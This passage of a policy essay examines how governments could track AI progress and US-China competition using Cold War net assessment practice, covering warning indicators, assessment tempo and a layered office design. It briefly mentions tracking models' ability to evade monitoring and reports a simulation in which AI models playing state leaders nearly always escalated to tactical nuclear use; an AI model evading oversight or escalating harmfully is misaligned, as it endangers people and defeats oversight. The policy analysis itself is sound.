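Acting on either indicator makes sense for a response that takes few resources and that officials can reverse, such as calling a meeting or sending inspectors to a laboratory. For a response that takes many resources, waiting for both could be better if missing a third of arrivals is acceptable. Real indicators are less independent than these two. One new training method could raise task length, research speed and benchmark scores together, and three false alarms would then look like confirmation.

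The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could easily have caused a false alarm. nostalgebraist recalls that people were understandably frightened when progress sped up, but the new rate then stayed roughly constant. An official who took this speedup for the start of a takeoff would have acted too early. The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 is similarly ambiguous, because gw thinks the company may simply have fixed its earlier pretraining problems.

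More data would help settle such cases, but waiting for it uses up warning time. If officials in the worked example required a second reading three months after the first, they would use up the two spare months and finish the response a month late.

Warning signs can also fail when change is gradual. If the phases that CNAS describes blurred together, no single reading would mark the arrival of AGI. Officials might get used to each small advance and never find one large enough to act on. They can guard against this by comparing every reading with a fixed starting point instead of the previous reading. China's missile buildup opposite Taiwan, for example, looked serious because of the accumulated total rather than any single year's additions.

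Several thresholds with modest responses are also safer than one threshold with a drastic response. When AI could do a week's work unaided, for example, the government might review security at the laboratories. At a month's work it might station inspectors there, and at three months' work it might restrict access to the models. Each step would do little harm if the signal turned out to be false. The plan should also specify what officials will do when a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models, as METR's nearly did. Otherwise the indicator could stop rising just as capability reached the level officials were watching for.

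### Proposals for government tracking

Proposals for tracking AI differ in what they measure and in who would act on the result.

| Proposal | What to track | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Inputs to AGI and performance thresholds for leading models | US government |
| Federation of American Scientists | Ability to automate research, work alone for long periods or contribute to military decisions | US government |
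| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | AI developers |
| Kaplan | Capability after full training, ability to evade monitoring and effect on the speed of AI research | AI developers, with outside auditors checking the figures |

CNAS's combination of input and performance indicators fits the warning-time condition best. Inputs such as chips and power give an early but vague signal, which suits the slow first steps of a long project. Responses that take a few months can wait for performance thresholds, which give a clearer signal later. But CNAS's recommendation does not name the thresholds.

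The Federation of American Scientists comes closer to naming such signs, and prefers them to academic benchmarks because they describe things that would change a country's power. They are harder to measure than benchmarks, as METR's trouble with open-ended tasks shows. The Federation also suggests watching for increased bioweapons activity, which would appear outside the AI industry and which no developer could conceal by withholding a model.

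Some of its other options would save time. Regular exchanges of information with developers, including reports of incidents, could speed up detection. A coordination center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center would bring intelligence, planning and policy staff together, which might speed up the decision. If these changes cut detection and decision from three months to one, the government would have eight of the nine months to respond instead of six.

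Developers can respond faster than governments because they control the models. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improving AI, according to Faisal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This rule would lengthen the warning time rather than shorten the response time. It would help most if Chinese laboratories also followed it, but checking whether they did would require access to unreleased models, which American officials now lack.

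## Producing assessments before they go out of date

Warning signs are of little use to an official whose assessment was out of date when it arrived. An assessment's tempo, meaning how long it takes to produce and how often its authors update it, limits how fast-moving a subject it can cover. Declassified papers from the 1950s and 1970s show the tempo of two very different assessment systems.

### How long the first assessments took

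Marshall could work quickly when a task did not depend on new intelligence. In March 1973, Kissinger put him in charge of an interagency group that had less than seven weeks to define net assessment and propose methods. Marshall presented the group's findings on the due date, 15 May.

The first real assessment was slower, taking about eleven months for the ground forces alone. In September Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) asked for a first report on American and Soviet ground forces by 1 November, although work on all the forces was to continue "over a long period of time". A summary was dated 22 May 1974, according to Saito's *米ソ冷戦期の戦略策定手法としてのネットアセスメント* (2024), a study based on declassified papers in the journal of Japan's naval staff college. Marshall sent the assessment to James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, in July.

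Marshall blamed the problems with this assessment on the intelligence agencies having much less data than he had expected. Barry Watts, one of his former staff members, blamed the committee that wrote it, whose members protected their own agencies' interests and produced a compromise. Marshall told Schlesinger that at least the first twelve pages were worth reading. The two men decided that a small staff under Marshall should write future assessments without a committee.

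The next major product came in December 1975, sixteen months later. It covered four military balances: nuclear forces, central Europe, naval forces, and the ability to send forces to distant conflicts. For each, the staff gave a basic assessment, the main uncertainties and the main asymmetries. They judged that the naval balance was moving against the United States, and Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, asked for more about it. He had a paper on the Navy by March 1976 and, by July, a strategy for the whole military competition that was about 70 pages long with its annexes.

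The later papers drew on data, contacts and a format that the staff had spent more than two years building. They also answered narrower questions, which took about three months each, so the office had not become four times as fast at the same work.

Some of the underlying data took even longer. In a letter from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) to a congressional committee, Marshall wrote that the CIA had put Soviet military spending at 6 to 8 percent of the economy, while he thought 10 to 20 percent more likely. He expected better estimates over "the next couple of years", but he already trusted the trend. Soviet military activity had grown steadily since at least 1964, while comparable American spending had fallen from 1969 to 1973. An assessor could therefore report the direction of the competition before knowing what share of the Soviet economy went to the military.

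Production did not get faster in later decades. The Office of Net Assessment (2020) told Senator Charles Grassley that it had published two large assessments since 2016, each based on years of research. It also commissioned about 50 outside studies a year and combined them into several smaller products.

The Washington Times (2016) reported complaints that ONA spent most of its money on outside research and rarely wrote a net assessment. It cited the biography by Krepinevich and Watts as evidence that the last formal assessment dated from the 1980s. The dispute is partly about definitions, because ONA counts many of its shorter products as net assessments. James Baker, who became director in 2015, reportedly argued that a full assessment could take years because solid information was scarce and few people could write one.

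At least one assessment stayed in demand for some time. According to the office's letter, two senior members of Congress praised a briefing on the loss of American military advantage, and in fiscal 2019 two senators asked ONA to give the same briefing to new members. This continued demand suggests that senior readers did not think the findings were out of date, though it does not prove that the findings were still correct.

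### An assessment every year

Eisenhower's Net Evaluation Subcommittee had to report by 15 November each year about a critical date "normally about three years in the future", under the directive in Lay (1958), *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee*. Skypek says the evaluations looked up to two years ahead, which fits the July 1961 briefing about a hypothetical war in the autumn of 1963. But the reports of 1957, 1958 and 1959 described wars in 1960, 1961 and 1962 respectively.

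Several rules helped the subcommittee keep to an annual cycle:

- The president approved the assumptions about how a war might start, so members did not have to argue about them after the work was finished.
- The staff could demand information from any agency, subject to security rules.
- Members who disagreed with a finding could record their dissent in a footnote instead of holding up the report.
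- Officers and CIA staff normally served for two years, and no more than half could leave in any one year.

The directive also required an extra report, which did not have to wait for November, whenever the subcommittee saw a change that would significantly alter the Soviet ability to damage the United States.

The narrow subject probably helped as much as the rules. The staff calculated the damage from an imagined nuclear war and did not have to explain Soviet society or the Soviet economy. Even so, CIA's *Recommendations Regarding the Continuation of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1960) shows that the 1959 evaluation was still unfinished in January 1960, and that the subcommittee's chairman had cancelled the 1960 evaluation after Eisenhower said he wanted no more during his term.

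The CIA memorandum also describes how an assessment's method can go out of date, which a yearly schedule cannot prevent. The staff had built elaborate methods for analysing air battles, because bombers would decide a war fought in the 1950s. By 1963 missiles would carry most of the weapons, and the damage would depend mainly on how many missiles there were, how well they worked and where they were aimed. Putting new figures into the old method every November would not have made it suit a missile war. The memorandum recommended disbanding the staff until the strategic situation changed.

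President Kennedy revived the reports, and the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) shows how their conclusions changed. In 1958 the subcommittee expected the balance of strength after a war to favor the United States, and in 1962 it expected American forces to remain superior. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even by striking first, and Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate. Some of this change came from the reports' different scenarios rather than from Soviet missiles. But a president who had read only the 1958 report would have had a badly outdated view by 1963.

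Robert McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee in December 1964. He wrote that its annual studies had been valuable in 1958, but their contribution was now "marginal" and other Pentagon offices did the same work better. He also considered its last report an inadequate basis for planning.

James Goodby, who worked on that report, gives another explanation. The report implied that defending Western Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder, and probably more expensive, than McNamara had claimed. Goodby recalls that McNamara was visibly angry at the briefing and proposed abolishing the subcommittee the next day. He thinks McNamara resented the military having an independent channel to the White House. Goodby told this story fifty years later, so the details may be unreliable. But it explains the timing better than duplication does, because the subcommittee had overlapped with other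 offices for years.

McNamara's stated reason still matters for designing a yearly report. Once readers knew that a nuclear war would devastate both countries, another calculation of the damage added little. A yearly report needs to concentrate on what has changed.

### What an 18-month study would have missed

A hypothetical study of the AI competition between the United States and China can show how well these production times would suit a subject that changes faster. If the study began in July 2025 and finished at the end of 2026, it would take eighteen months, which is not slow by ONA's standards.

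In October 2025 the analysts could have used the new Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and judges compare the results with a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the index, found that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. A cautious analyst might have concluded that AI could not yet replace freelance workers. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the index.

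A second test, ARC-AGI-3, did not exist when the study began. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

These two results exaggerate the general speed of progress, because researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, and scores that start near zero have a long way to rise. The Remote Labor Index is more worrying for an assessor because it uses paid work. An official still relying on its first score would have thought AI could handle one project in forty, when it could handle two in five.

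| Finding | Evidence during the study | Position by late 2026 | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents can do little freelance work | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% | No |
| AI cannot handle unfamiliar reasoning environments | Under 1% in March 2026 | 70 to 79% on the standard setup | No |
| The United States denies China its advanced chips | Presumption of denial in 2025 | Case-by-case review for the H200 since January 2026 | Only in part |
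| The United States leads in models by several months | Average of seven months from 2023 to January 2026 | Six to nine months, by one estimate | Yes |
| The United States gets most new AI compute | 72% since 2022 | 78% in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| Both countries' AI plans depend heavily on chip supply | Taiwan packages most advanced chips, and China relies on weaker ones | Little change | Yes |

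Findings that compared the two countries stayed accurate for longer than findings about what AI could do. American and Chinese models both improved enormously, so the lag between them changed much less than their abilities. Similarly, at the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI reported in January 2026, the world's computing capacity would have grown almost sixfold during the study. That would have made any count of chips obsolete, but not an estimate of the American share.

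This is encouraging for net assessment, whose main product is a comparison. However, a lead of the same length can matter more when capability grows faster, so the analysts could have been right about the lead in December 2026 but wrong about its importance.

Institutions and infrastructure changed slowly in this period, but a government can change a rule in a day. A decision by President Trump made the finding about export controls partly out of date, and a blockade of Taiwan would have overturned the finding about chip supply just as abruptly.

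### How long a figure lasts

An assessor can estimate how long a figure will stay accurate enough to use before deciding how often to update it. If a quantity doubles every D months and readers can tolerate an error of up to a factor of f, the figure stays within that error for D × log₂(f) months. For readers who can tolerate a factor of 1.5, this is about 0.58 times the doubling time.

| Quantity | Growth | Life of the figure |
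|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubles every 4 months | About 2 months |
| World AI computing capacity | Doubles every 7 months | About 4 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data center | Doubles every 10 months | About 6 months |
| A quantity that grows by 5 percent a year | Doubles every 14 years | About 8 years |

A figure is oldest just before its replacement arrives, when its age equals the production time (from collecting the figure to delivering it to readers) plus the renewal interval. If analysts deliver a figure two weeks after collecting it and replace it every month, it is six weeks old by then, which is recent enough for every row in the table.

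A yearly report that takes two months to write leaves readers with figures up to 14 months old, so it suits quantities that double no faster than about every two years. If data collection for a study ends nine months before delivery and the office replaces the study every three years, readers will be using figures up to 45 months old. A figure that old is still within a factor of 1.5 of the current value only if the quantity grows by less than about 11 percent a year.

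None of the three schedules suits the whole subject. A yearly report would be too infrequent for tracking the length of tasks AI can do, but needlessly frequent for a country's school system. The calculation also assumes smooth growth, so the assessor needs something like the 1958 provision for an extra report when there is a sudden change, such as a new export rule or a theft of model weights.

### A slow study with faster layers

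The most practical design probably divides the assessment into three layers. A core study would cover what changes slowly, a yearly review would test the study's assumptions, and a monthly update would replace the figures that go out of date fastest. The staff numbers below are estimates.

| Layer | Subject | Renewal | People | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core study | Administration, alliances, education, electricity, chip manufacturing and military doctrine | Every three years | Five or six senior analysts, including China specialists, an economist and a chip engineer | Secret information about both countries |
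| Review of assumptions | Whether the reasons behind each finding still hold | Every year | Two or three people who did not write the core study | The full core study, its evidence and its dissents |
| Update of fast measures | Model capabilities, the length of the lead, chip shipments and new data centers | Every month | Two or three technical analysts | Public data, trade records and agreements with AI developers |

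The core study needs the most access to confidential information. Intelligence agencies know more about Chinese institutions than outsiders do, but the analysts also need an honest account of American weaknesses. Skypek, citing a former assistant to Marshall, notes that the armed services are not always eager to give a civilian office evidence that reflects badly on their own forces. Private companies, which build most American AI, may be even less willing because they have no duty to explain their problems to the Pentagon. The office would need a secretary of defense prepared to demand information on its behalf, as the 1958 directive did for the subcommittee.

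It also needs permanent staff. Military officers typically change jobs every two or three years, so an officer might arrive in time for one core study and leave before anyone could judge its findings. With a mix of permanent civilian analysts and visiting officers, some of the staff would remember why the last study reached its conclusions.

People other than the authors should do the yearly reviews, because the authors may be attached to the premise of their own work. For each finding, the core study would list its assumptions and the evidence that would overturn them. For example, "China cannot run the best AI on a large scale" assumes that export controls hold, that Chinese factories make too few good chips, and that models need many chips to run. The reviewers would check all three. They would also check whether the method still fits the competition, because the bomber calculations of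 the 1950s failed in that respect.

The monthly analysts need the least secrecy and the most technical skill. Much of their material is public, and they could publish most of it. Their main difficulty is getting access to unreleased models, which the government would have to arrange with developers. Each month they should update the figures and report when one crosses a threshold named in the core study. Rewriting the assessment every month would return the office to the news cycle that Bracken warns against.

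Those thresholds connect the layers. If a finding depends on the United States having at least three times as much compute as China, the office can record that ratio with the finding. When the monthly figures fall below three to one, the reviewers reopen the finding without waiting for the end of the year. Without such rules, the office would publish new numbers alongside conclusions that no longer followed from them.

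### Who could do this work

The three layers would need about nine to twelve people. ONA used to have about a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million to $20 million a year. At $300,000 each, twelve people would cost $3.6 million, which would leave most of a budget that size for outside research and wargames.

Money was therefore probably not the main limit on ONA's output. Even if fifty studies a year had used up a $20 million budget, they would have cost an average of $400,000 each, and some were much cheaper. The office told Grassley it had paid $47,677 for a 2009 workshop report on Americans' willingness to fight. A small staff had to read and judge all these studies and combine them with secret material, and Baker gave the lack of people able to do that as one reason for the slow pace.

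In 2016, the Joint Staff, which serves the nation's most senior military officers, tried to produce more assessments by starting its own on China and Russia. Baker advised it to use a group of three or four people instead of a large office. He had an interest in discouraging a competitor, but the failure of the committee in 1974 supports his advice.

ONA's recent history shows how easily an office can lose its capacity. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure. *Office of Net Assessment* lists 13 March as the end of Baker's term. CNAS (2025) objected that the Pentagon was losing an independent center for strategic thinking and should urgently reconsider. The Pentagon restored a reduced version of the office in October.

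The seven-month closure was short compared with a three-year study, but experts who leave may not return, and outside researchers may find other clients. The closure also came just before a period of very fast progress in AI. CNAS (2024) had already argued that Washington lacked the capacity for long-term analysis of technology, so even the full office was not an adequate base for the monthly layer.

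Two allies have tried other arrangements. One is Britain, where a think tank proposed a net assessment office in November 2018, in a paper introduced by a former head of the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence set up the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in May 2022. The word "Challenge" suggests a role like that of the yearly reviewers. The office was created three and a half years after it was proposed, so anyone who plans to create a new institution before AGI arrives may run out of time.

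Australia tied net assessment to spending. According to Saito, the government's defense review of April 2023 called for planning based on net assessment, so that the country could move from a balanced force able to meet many threats to one focused on the most important threats. This gives the assessors a definite reader and deadline. But services that stand to lose money because of the findings would have a strong reason to dispute them, as the agencies did in 1974.

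### Whether AI can speed up the work

AI can already read, translate and summarize far faster than a person, but those tasks are only part of a study. Suppose an 18-month study spends six months obtaining data, six on reading and analysis, three on wargames and three on review by other agencies. If AI made the reading and analysis ten times as fast and halved the time for the wargames, the study would still take about eleven months. Most of that time would be spent waiting for people to release information or approve text.

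The early assessments suffered from those delays. A better summary would not have supplied the data that the intelligence agencies lacked in 1974, or stopped committee members from defending their own agencies. AI would have been more helpful with ONA's 50 outside studies a year. Grassley questioned how the office checked its contractors' work. ONA replied that it routinely reviewed sources but did not require peer review, which it thought could discourage bold analysis. A model could trace every citation in a report within minutes, but it could not establish that an interview had taken place.

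AI can also make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people on questions about future events, using a score based on the squared error of each probability (lower is better). In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. On the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. The comparison is now more than a year old, so an office should test current models itself before relying on their forecasts.

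Good scores on such questions would be most useful for the monthly layer. A model could update hundreds of probabilities about chip shipments, new laws or model releases every night, and the analysts would soon learn how often it was right. The core study covers questions such as whether Chinese institutions can put AGI to use, which may take a decade to settle, so the analysts could wait years to learn whether the model was right. Testing it on historical cases doesn't solve this problem, because its training data usually include what happened next.

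Wargames are easier to run in large numbers. RAND took a year to complete 52 runs of its AGI games, and AI players could complete thousands in that time. An AI agent can also play only one side, as in CSIS's cyber exercise, which keeps people in the game and takes less time from China experts, who are scarce.

Games played entirely by AI are harder to interpret. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, and the models never chose to accommodate an opponent. These results might reflect how crises escalate, or only how these models play. More runs would not settle the question. If the models escalated in 95 percent of games where human leaders would do so in 5 percent, a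 thousand runs would only give a more precise estimate of the models' rate.

It would be sensible to have AI search many versions of a scenario for surprising outcomes, then have experienced people play the few versions that matter. The players would test whether the surprises were plausible, and officials would still get practice, which is one of the main benefits of a game.

Security limits all of these uses. A net assessment contains some of the most damaging facts about a country's own weaknesses, so analysts could not put it into an ordinary commercial service. A model approved for a classified network might be months behind the best one available. Using models to assess AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the office would be relying on a company's product to judge that company's progress and safety. Using models from at least two developers, and recording where the models'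 outputs differed, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Quick judgments and sustained effort

Some people who want to apply net assessment to AI think the field needs faster ways to reach a judgment that takes account of every important consideration instead of a single measure. This seems to conflict with Marshall's view in 1972. He thought that suitable methods did not yet exist, and wrote that the most productive resource in net assessment was "sustained hard intellectual effort".

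Marshall did not mean that an answer had to be polished, since one lesson he took from RAND was that a mediocre answer to a good question was more useful than a splendid answer to a poor one. Finding the right question took much of the effort, and it is the step that haste harms most. For example, the staff who calculated bomber battles could have worked twice as fast and still not noticed that missiles had made the calculation less important.

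The papers of 1975 and 1976 suggest how to combine sustained and quick work. The staff produced the naval paper in about three months because they had already worked out how the American and Soviet navies differed and what they did not know. A newcomer would have spent much of that time learning what to ask. Sustained effort improves later quick judgments, so an office that does only quick work will gradually have less knowledge to base it on.

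This is a good argument for keeping a core study, but it does not justify waiting for one. An 18-month study begun in December 2026 would appear in June 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, the first edition would come too late for some of the most important decisions.

An office starting now should therefore reverse the usual order. It could write a short core assessment in three months from existing research, using the December 1975 format of a basic assessment, the main uncertainties and the main asymmetries. The monthly updates could begin at once. The analysts would spend the following year on the uncertainties that mattered most to pending decisions, replacing parts of the first draft as they finished new ones. Starting with a rough version would at least give officials something to read if AGI arrived early, and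 little would be lost if it arrived late.
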